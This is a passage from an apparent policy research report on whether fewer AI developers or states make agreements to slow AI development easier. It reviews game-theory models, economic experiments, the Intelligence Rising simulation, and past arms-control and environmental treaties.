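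An inspector who checks a project's pace will usually also learn how advanced the project is. Judging by the models, the inspector should report whether the project has kept to the terms but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to success. However, Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreement.

### From haste to agreement

The models measure how strongly competition pushes developers to hurry. They do not predict whether states will sign an agreement, because none of them includes a negotiation. In Gan's model, a common rule binds every lab from the start, and Gan leaves verified restraint between countries to a separate paper. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can last once both firms expect it, but not how firms already racing could come to expect it.

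In Gan's figures, an agreement raises each lab's expected payoff by a larger factor when there are more labs. Under a common rule, each lab's expected payoff is about 1.8 times what it is in the race with two labs, 3.3 times with three, and 4.4 times with four.

The temptation to cheat also grows with the number of labs. Once every lab has slowed to the common pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent to the industry. For a lab to delay alone, the month would have to be worth 20 times that with two labs, 33 times with three and more than 40 times with four. More labs therefore increase both the value of an agreement and the need to enforce it.

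No one can impose a common rule on two governments the way a government can on the labs in its own country. Governments should care about losses that don't appear in any company's accounts, such as the deaths of their citizens, which gives them more reason to slow down. But they may care more than companies do about who wins. If the United States and China each controlled their own labs, n in Armstrong and colleagues' formula would be 2 however many companies there were, and the danger would depend largely on e, the enmity between the two governments.

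## Experiments and simulation games on the number of parties

The models in the last section assume that developers calculate their own interests correctly. Real people may be more trusting or more suspicious than that. Economists have tested how groups behave when everyone would gain from restraint, and AI policy researchers have asked people to play rival companies and governments.

### What repeated play predicts

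Rivals who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to hold back. If they meet repeatedly, they can punish cheating, and restraint may become the better choice. Suppose N equal rivals share a gain of 1 in every round as long as they all hold back. A rival that defects takes the whole gain once, then cooperation ends and nobody gets anything more. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round.

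- Holding back in every round is worth (1/N)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1/(N(1 − δ)).
- Defecting is worth 1.
- Holding back is at least as good if N(1 − δ) ≤ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.50 with two rivals, 0.67 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.90 with ten. The threshold rises because each new rival reduces what the others earn by holding back but leaves the reward for defecting unchanged.

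The discount factor also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose the rivals are perfectly patient, but each round has a probability h of being the last, perhaps because one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. Then δ is 1 − h, and the rivals can cooperate only if h is no more than 1/N. This limit is 50 per cent for two rivals, 20 per cent for five and 10 per cent for ten.

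A fast takeoff makes h larger. It also leaves time for fewer rounds, since a round lasts as long as it takes to notice a defection and respond. If that takes six months, a one-year takeoff has two rounds and a ten-year takeoff has twenty.

The formula gives only the minimum patience required for cooperation. Rivals more patient than this may still fail to cooperate, since everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. The formula doesn't apply to a trust dilemma, where a party gains nothing by defecting against a cooperative rival, even in a single round.

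### Collusion among two to five firms

The most direct laboratory evidence on the number of parties comes from experiments on collusion, in which firms hold back production to keep the price high. Collusion harms customers, but the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, much as AI projects can when pacing development.

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. If two firms colluded, each would produce 25 units and earn 1,250. A firm that cheated could produce 37.5 units and earn 1,406, which is 12.5 per cent more. If five firms colluded, each would produce 10 units and earn 500, and a firm that cheated could earn 900, which is 80 per cent more.

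Five firms also lose more than two if collusion breaks down, because ordinary competition would cut their profits by 44 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for two firms. The discount factor needed for collusion therefore rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.64 with five, a much smaller increase than in the simple formula, where a defector takes everything.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. They found some collusion between two firms. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium quantity, meaning that they competed normally. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at least the equilibrium quantity.

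Collusion disappeared much faster than the modest rise in the threshold would suggest. One likely reason is that punishment is harder to target in a larger group. When there are only two firms and one sees the price fall, it knows the other is responsible. In a group of four, a firm that raises its output to punish a cheat also hurts the two firms that kept to the arrangement.

Later experiments have mostly also found more collusion with fewer firms. According to the review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the difference between two and four firms, and Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant when the players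 were managers.

The last two results come from markets where the firms could not communicate. Governments can, so the collapse of cooperation at four parties is probably too pessimistic a guide to diplomacy. Cooperation can also take time to develop. In one experiment with 1,200 rounds, groups of two and three competed hard for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then slowly became more collusive. A fast AI takeoff might not leave rivals enough time to start cooperating.

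### A target that everyone has to reach

Unlike collusion experiments, the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) includes an equivalent of a catastrophe. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability announced in advance.

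A student who paid a fair share would put in €20 and keep €20. If nobody paid, each student could expect to keep €4 when the probability of loss was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent, and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90 per cent, one of ten at 50 per cent, and none at 10 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent made financial sense, but half the groups failed at 90 per cent even though each member of a successful group could expect to keep about five times as much as if nobody had paid.

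Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn and do better if they played again. States that failed to prevent an AI catastrophe, however, might not get a second attempt.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let players negotiate before contributing. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into forty groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, every member lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips, which was more than the 100 €0.10 chips it had.

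Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In others the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had contributed.

| What the students knew | Average proposed target | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
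|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The only two groups that failed did so because one student in each gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much, and most students broke their pledges.

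The students' incentives explain the difference. With a threshold of 150, they face a trust dilemma, because if everyone else contributes 15 chips, a student can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays. A €1 chip is therefore worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to its buyer, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

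Group size affects that calculation. In a two-player version with a threshold between 20 and 40 chips, the value of an expensive chip to its buyer would rise to €0.80. That is still less than the price, so the dilemma would remain, but players would be much less tempted to cheat.

Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary group size, so their results cannot show whether two players would have done better than ten. But groups of ten cooperated almost perfectly when they could talk and knew how much they had to contribute in total. This is strong evidence against any claim that a large number of parties makes agreement impossible.

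Unfortunately, AI looks more like the version with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it, or how much development would have to slow to prevent this. A government can hope that the limit is a little further away, and that its own contribution will make no difference.

Other experiments also suggest that the threshold matters. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups usually did worse when the threshold was uncertain. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg), found that groups could cope with a little uncertainty but not a lot. Better evidence about where the danger lies could therefore help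 governments agree even if the number of AI projects stayed the same.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face a threshold, even an uncertain one, than when they face only gradual damage. By analogy, a government that believes in a point of no return for AI may hold back more than one that expects only a steady increase in accidents.

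### The shared-loss game applied to AI

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied a game of this kind to AI in a computer simulation. They divided a population of 100 AI researchers into groups of 1 to 20. Each researcher either follows an ethical norm, which costs a fraction c of their wealth, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in that group loses a fraction m of their wealth with probability r. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better.

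Cooperation was always easier in smaller groups. A researcher's choice prevents the loss only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short. Suppose at least half the group must cooperate and each other member does so with probability one half. The chance that one researcher's choice decides the outcome is then 50 per cent in a group of two, 38 per cent in a group of five, 25 per cent in a group of ten and 18 per cent in a group of twenty. Cooperating is worthwhile only if that chance, multiplied by the expected loss rm, is greater than c.

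In the simulation, cooperation also became less likely as the proportion of cooperators needed rose, and in demanding cases the population hardly ever stayed cooperative. An agreement to prevent a fast takeoff, which one party could defeat by cheating, might be an especially demanding case.

These results do not directly support having fewer AI developers, because the players are researchers deciding whether to follow a norm, and there is no prize for finishing first. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with many small, independent groups, such as individual laboratories, so that successful cooperation can spread by imitation. This makes sense when a group that fails harms only itself. If one laboratory's failure could harm everyone, success in the other groups would offer much less protection.

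LaCroix and Mohseni also discuss an ethics recommendation meant for UNESCO's 193 member states. They suggest a common framework that lets each state work out the details. That might help with ethical guidelines, but states that fear a breakout would probably want their rivals to have less freedom to interpret the rules.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it.

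Players also earned more points per round from unsafe development, but it increased the risk of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. A player who chose it every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

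People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent. This was tempting because a single unsafe round against an entirely safe rival would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Players were somewhat more reckless when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but those facing 60 and 90 per cent behaved almost identically. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that those two groups would differ and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

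Players' choices were more closely related to what their rivals had just done. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. The effect was weaker, and only marginally significant, in an analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan to test for this effect before collecting the data.

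The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is less convincing. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices when both players had just been safe, but the association was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the association disappeared or reversed. The experiment better supports the idea that reckless choices provoke more reckless choices than the idea that laggards are the main danger.

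Every race in the experiment had two players, and a player's setback hurt only that player. The experiment therefore shows that two rivals are enough for a race, but not whether a third would make things worse or whether a shared catastrophe would make people more careful.

### Companies and governments in *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI advances. Most versions have four teams, two for states and two for companies. On each turn, teams negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort, and can keep some of these decisions secret. The exercise can end with "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then usually helps decide whether that AI is safe.

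*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety when talking to governments, but often gave it lower priority in their own decisions. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to make the game end badly.

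Governments often tried to negotiate near the end of a game, but usually ran out of time before finding terms that suited both sides. When they did rush out an agreement, players often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. One company, for example, signed a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. In the most successful games, players recognized the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and eventually agreed to treaties with strong verification.

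The four teams tended to form two blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Cooperation usually required governments to take more control, by partnering with companies or nationalising them. This supports distinguishing the number of companies from the number of parties to a treaty. Even with only two blocs, agreement was difficult.

Early versions of the exercise also added other teams, but those that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly regulate its development had few useful options and rarely changed the outcome. A new participant in international talks may therefore matter much less than a new AI project at the frontier. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not compare games that differed only in the number of frontier developers, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of adding one.

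The exercise was also partly designed to produce the behaviour its creators observed, since they wrote rules under which companies race ahead unless governments act early. The same people ran the games, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and interpreted the results. Only 17 of the 43 games had written reports. The repeated failures to cooperate are still informative, especially since at least 39 games included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so, but they are weak evidence of how often real governments would fail.

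### Can students and role-players stand in for states?

The most obvious objection to the laboratory experiments is their tiny stakes. A student in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment started with €31, which is hardly comparable to national survival. With more at stake, people might take greater care, but they might also be more afraid to trust a rival.

The results may depend more on the structure of the games than on the people playing them. Barrett and Dannenberg found that students who disliked risk behaved much like the others, and Fernández Domingos and Han found the same in their race. But changing what students knew about the threshold changed their behaviour completely. States facing a similar structure may have similar trouble, even with more experienced negotiators.

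Unlike the students in the experiments, states can also change the structure of the game. They can inspect one another, delay a concession until a rival has made one, or restrict trade with countries that refuse to join, as Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate treaties. But each student decided alone, while a government has to persuade its legislature, its armed forces and its companies.

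Role-playing by experts captures more of these complications, but players know that the exercise will be over by the end of the day. A team that breaks an agreement on the last turn therefore faces no later consequences, which probably makes betrayal more common than in ordinary diplomacy. In a fast takeoff, though, governments might also believe that they were on the last turn, and the failed negotiations in *Intelligence Rising* are most relevant to that situation.

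None of these studies varies the number of rivals in a game that has both a prize for winning and a catastrophe for everyone. A fairly simple extension of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could do so by running the race with two, three and five players and wiping out everyone's earnings if the winner suffers a setback. Letting some groups negotiate first would show whether talking helps as much in a race as it did when students knew the threshold.

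## What past agreements on dangerous technologies show

Governments have tried many times to control dangerous technologies. Sometimes two rivals failed to agree even when no one else was blocking a deal, yet some agreements have nearly 200 members. The cases below differ in how many states had to consent, how much depended on private companies, who already had the technology, and how anyone could check compliance.

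### One bomb and two superpowers

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. An agreement to control them needed above all the consent of the Soviet Union, which was developing its own. Private companies had little say, because governments controlled and paid for nuclear work. The two countries still failed to agree, which suggests that having few parties is not enough to make agreement easy.

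*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the American proposal for international control of atomic energy took shape. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The following March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that had such a plant of its own would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement was to rely more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so the plan depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together.

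Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, presented a tougher version in June. It added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. Days later the Soviet Union answered with the Gromyko Plan, under which countries would renounce and destroy their bombs first and controls would follow. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

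The American and Soviet plans of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons each required the other side to take the larger risk first. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure to agree was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 American officials had given up hope of a deal. Some American support for international control had been cynical from the start. Still, influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb, which is rare.

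### The same rivals a generation later

The superpowers did reach agreements later, although there were still two of them. In 1963 they and Britain agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been trying since 1958 to ban underground tests as well. Countries could detect above-ground tests from abroad, but they could mistake an underground test for an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The three governments banned only the tests they could detect from abroad. This is unusually clear evidence that verification matters, because the parties, the year and the weapon were the same for both kinds of test.

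The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, but in 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missile launchers and missile defences. By then, unlike in 1946, each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, and each had satellites that could count the other's launchers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports a similar argument by Boudreaux that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

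Verification later became much more intrusive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which let each side inspect suspect sites at short notice and keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. But despite a long record of inspections, Russia stopped them under New START, the last of these treaties, in August 2022. It suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could confirm that the other was doing so.

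### Five navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 they, France and Italy agreed to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to cap their fleets:

| Country | Battleship limit (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
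| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had wanted 70 per cent but accepted 60 after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew the lowest figure Tokyo would accept.

Private shipyards built many of the warships, but a government could stop construction by cancelling its orders. Three American shipbuilders later paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement at the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. The conference failed, though historians mostly blame a dispute between Britain and the United States over cruisers.

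The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Governments relied on notifying one another, because battleships took years to build in yards that foreign diplomats could watch. Smaller violations were easier to hide. When an Italian cruiser stopped at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was well above the 10,000-ton limit.

The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, but competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The United States, Britain and Japan closed that gap in 1930. In 1934, three years after invading Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty had five parties throughout, so the number of parties doesn't explain why it first succeeded and later collapsed. The other parties still had a long time to respond to Japan's withdrawal, since the limits stayed in force for two years after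 its notice and a new battleship took several more years to build.

### A bargain between those with the bomb and those without

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes how governments tried to prevent this. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that no state should pass nuclear weapons technology to a state without the bomb. They then needed the consent of the states without the bomb, several of which could have built one within years. Many objected to a permanent division into states that could have the bomb and states that could not. The superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968.

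Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty is not the only reason, because some countries relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. The historian Swango disputes that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons. Some studies find that states that receive such help are more likely to seek a bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

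Stafford and Trager model when such a trade could prevent an AI race. The leader shares its ordinary discoveries with a laggard, which in return gives up pursuing the most powerful technology. Paying the laggard to stop its research often works less well, because the gap then grows until the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap from growing, so the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader breaks the deal.

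When the stakes are high, an agreement may require a moderate gap between the leader and the laggard, because a laggard that is very close prefers to race and a leader that is very far ahead has no need to share. The nuclear case fits this pattern fairly well, since a few states were close enough to worry the superpowers and most were not close enough to refuse a deal. It also suggests that an extra AI project could help diplomacy by giving a leader a reason to make a deal it would otherwise not consider.

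The treaty's later history shows the limits of inspection. An opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. After years of sanctions, Iran and six powers reached a deal in 2015. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance as American sanctions tightened. According to Wasil and colleagues, the other powers continued to support the deal but could not make up for the loss of its most powerful member.

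### Why broad treaties often achieve little

The economist Scott Barrett developed the best-known theory of how the number of countries affects treaties. A self-enforcing treaty has no outside authority to enforce it, so each member must gain by staying in and be willing to carry out any threat the treaty contains. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) studies when such treaties can work. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a simpler version of the theory, based on a prisoner's dilemma with any number of countries.

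In one of his examples, a country that cooperates gives up 4, and every country, including itself, gains 3. No country would cooperate alone, because it would have a net loss of 1.

- Two countries that both cooperate get 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 each. If one leaves, the other stops cooperating, since it would lose 1 by continuing. The country that left then gets nothing, so neither leaves.
- Three countries that all cooperate get 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 each. If one leaves, the other two still get 2 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they continue. The country that left gets 6, which is better than 5.

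Three countries are therefore already too many. If there are five, two sign and three stay out. The signatories get 2 each and the outsiders get 6 each, for a total of 22. Full cooperation would have given all five a combined 55.

In the general version of this example, the cost is c and the benefit to each country is d. All N countries can sustain cooperation only if

N ≤ 1 + c/d

and each of them then gains Nd − c. A higher cost or a lower benefit raises the limit on numbers but also reduces the gain. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, as many as 150 countries can cooperate, but each gains only 1. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, 150 countries would gain 446 each from full cooperation, but only two would sign. Barrett concludes that the world can sustain full cooperation among nearly all countries only when there is little to gain from it.

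This is more pessimistic than the simple repeated-game model, in which any number of rivals can cooperate if they are patient enough. Barrett points out that governments can meet and renegotiate. After a defection, the others would be better off forgiving it than imposing a permanent punishment that also hurts them, and everyone knows this in advance. Talking helped the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment coordinate, but it can also make a threat to punish defection less credible.

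It would also not be enough for states to keep their promises. In one version of his model, Barrett assumes that every signatory complies, and the number of signatories is still limited because no rule obliges a state to sign. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states mostly comply with treaties because they avoid treaties that require much of them. If so, a high rate of compliance is poor evidence that a demanding AI agreement would last.

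Agreements among small groups of countries have done better. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a successful example. Only four countries took part: the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada (which Britain represented when the first version was signed in 1911). They banned hunting seals at sea, and the countries that owned the breeding islands shared their sealskins with those that gave up hunting.

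Two parties are a special case in Barrett's theory because they can always sustain full cooperation. This is encouraging for the United States and China only if they meet the theory's assumptions that each country can see what the others do and that the game goes on indefinitely. In AI development, one country could break an agreement in secret, or end the game by gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

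### How the Montreal Protocol escaped

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed it at first, and almost every country has since joined. Members have phased out nearly all production of CFCs.

Barrett's limit did not apply to the Montreal Protocol because rich countries did not face a prisoner's dilemma. A ban was so valuable to each of them that it would have wanted one even if no other country acted. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States cut CFCs on its own, the benefits to the country would be about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Barrett therefore considers the gains from cooperation small, because much of the benefit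 would have come without a treaty.

Poorer countries still had less reason to give up CFCs, and factories could still move to countries outside the treaty. Members gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply and later a fund to cover their costs. They also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. As more countries joined, these restrictions made staying out more costly, so joining became more like a trust dilemma. Barrett notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such mechanism.

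The small number of producers also helped. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Most substitutes were not yet on the market when governments signed the protocol, but a few large chemical companies had the research budgets to develop them and could expect to sell them once the old products were gone. Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that having fewer companies helps. But that depends on the companies being able to profit from restraint, and AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

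Countries report their own production, but scientists can independently detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Chemical plants and drug laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons that a state could make with ordinary industrial equipment. Nearly every country has joined both, and each treaty affects a large private industry, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors.

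The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors visit military sites and thousands of ordinary chemical plants. The chemical industry, including the American Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped negotiators design these inspections and took part in trials of them. The industry obtained rules that let companies cover sensitive equipment and keep their data confidential. The association then urged the US Senate to approve the treaty, partly because members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. It thought American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the US stayed out.

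By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and other members suspended some of its rights. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member used its power to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected violator.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives no one the power to inspect. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. In 1995 a group of countries, which grew to more than fifty, began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. They worked by consensus, and in July 2001, when the text was nearly complete, the United States rejected it and said that further changes would not save it.

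Wasil and colleagues say the United States rejected verification for this treaty because of concerns about proprietary information. American drug companies had indeed lobbied for years against routine visits, because inspectors could learn and reveal how a company grew a valuable microbe. But the American government also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and could expose its own secret research on defences against biological attack. A few weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed some of that research, including a small germ factory that officials had built from commercially available parts.

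Industry opposition was probably a contributing cause of the protocol's failure but not the decisive one. European drug companies had similar worries, but their governments wanted the protocol. American drug companies helped weaken the proposed visits and left the protocol with few domestic supporters, but the US government's objections would probably have been enough to defeat it.

The two industries may also have disagreed about inspection because it would have worked differently for each. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons generally requires large quantities of known ingredients. A biological weapon can begin with a single vial, and workers can sterilise the equipment before an inspector arrives. A visit to a drug company could therefore prove less about compliance than a visit to a chemical company, and it could also reveal more commercial secrets. The chemical industry was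 inspected even though it had many companies.

### Few players, or many players in small groups

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue that cooperation is easier with fewer players, because cooperation among rivals depends on reciprocity. A state must be able to identify a defector and direct its retaliation at that defector, and it must have enough reason to retaliate itself rather than leave it to others. All of this becomes harder in larger groups, as it seemed to in the collusion experiments.

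Axelrod and Keohane also answer their own argument by noting that states can change the structure of the problem, either by dividing a large negotiation into deals between a few parties or by creating an institution that identifies violators. Several of the treaties above grew from deals between a few parties. Three governments wrote the 1963 test ban and then invited all others to join, and two agreed on the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

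According to a VoxEU article on climate treaties, negotiating among only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, even if they ended up with two or three competing treaties, because it would leave out countries whose emissions hardly matter. Splitting the United Nations into smaller blocs that each negotiate separately would not help with a global problem. An AI agreement could similarly start with the United States and China, since nearly all frontier projects are there. Other countries would matter more if they could catch up quickly using open weights.

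### Numbers compared with rivalry and verification

The table shows how many states' consent was essential to each agreement and how easy it was to check compliance. The numbers for the larger treaties involve some judgement, because a treaty with 190 members may depend on only a few of them.

| Case | Essential parties | Private firms | Could others detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
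| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 2 | Minor | Only with intrusive inspections | No agreement |
| Tests above ground, 1963 | 3 | Minor | Yes, from abroad | Banned |
| Tests underground, 1963 | 3 | Minor | Not reliably | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | Contractors | Mostly, by watching shipyards | Battleship limits lasted until 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 2, plus states close to a bomb | Minor | Partly, with inspections | Nine nuclear states instead of dozens |
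| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Main producing countries | Few producers, helpful in the end | Yes, from the atmosphere | CFCs nearly gone |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Dozens | Many, helpful | Mostly, with inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Dozens | Many, often opposed | Disputed | No agreement |

The ease of detecting cheating separates the successes from the failures fairly well, while the number of parties does not. Rivalry also mattered, mostly through the balance of power and what each government wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they reached agreement in 1972, but neither could hope to disarm the other. Japan, by contrast, left the naval treaty when it no longer accepted a permanently inferior position.

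Having more parties made some negotiations more fragile. The biological weapons protocol needed consensus among more than fifty countries, so a refusal by the United States was enough to end it. But even a much smaller group would have needed US consent.

Verification can itself cause conflict. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating may also expose a state's weaknesses. The review of nuclear analogies reports a related finding by Ding, who studied American cooperation with other nuclear powers on nuclear safety. More complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because sharing them risked revealing sensitive information.

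Most of these agreements took a long time. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol, and talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. Governments can be faster when the terms are simple. The Washington naval conference lasted less than three months. The final talks on the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks, but they followed five years of negotiation. If takeoff lasted a year, governments would probably have to settle most of the terms of an AI agreement before it began.

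### How much eight cases can prove

Eight cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. If every negotiation had an even chance of success, regardless of the number of parties, a comparison of four negotiations between few parties and four between many would still show one group with at least two more successes than the other about 29 per cent of the time. The real cases are also not independent, since the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union affected most of them.

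These cases are also not a random sample, because people remember negotiations that produced a famous treaty or a famous failure. If having many rivals usually discourages governments from negotiating at all, its worst effect would be in cases that never reached a conference. The smallest negotiations are also often between the bitterest enemies, which could hide an advantage of having few parties.

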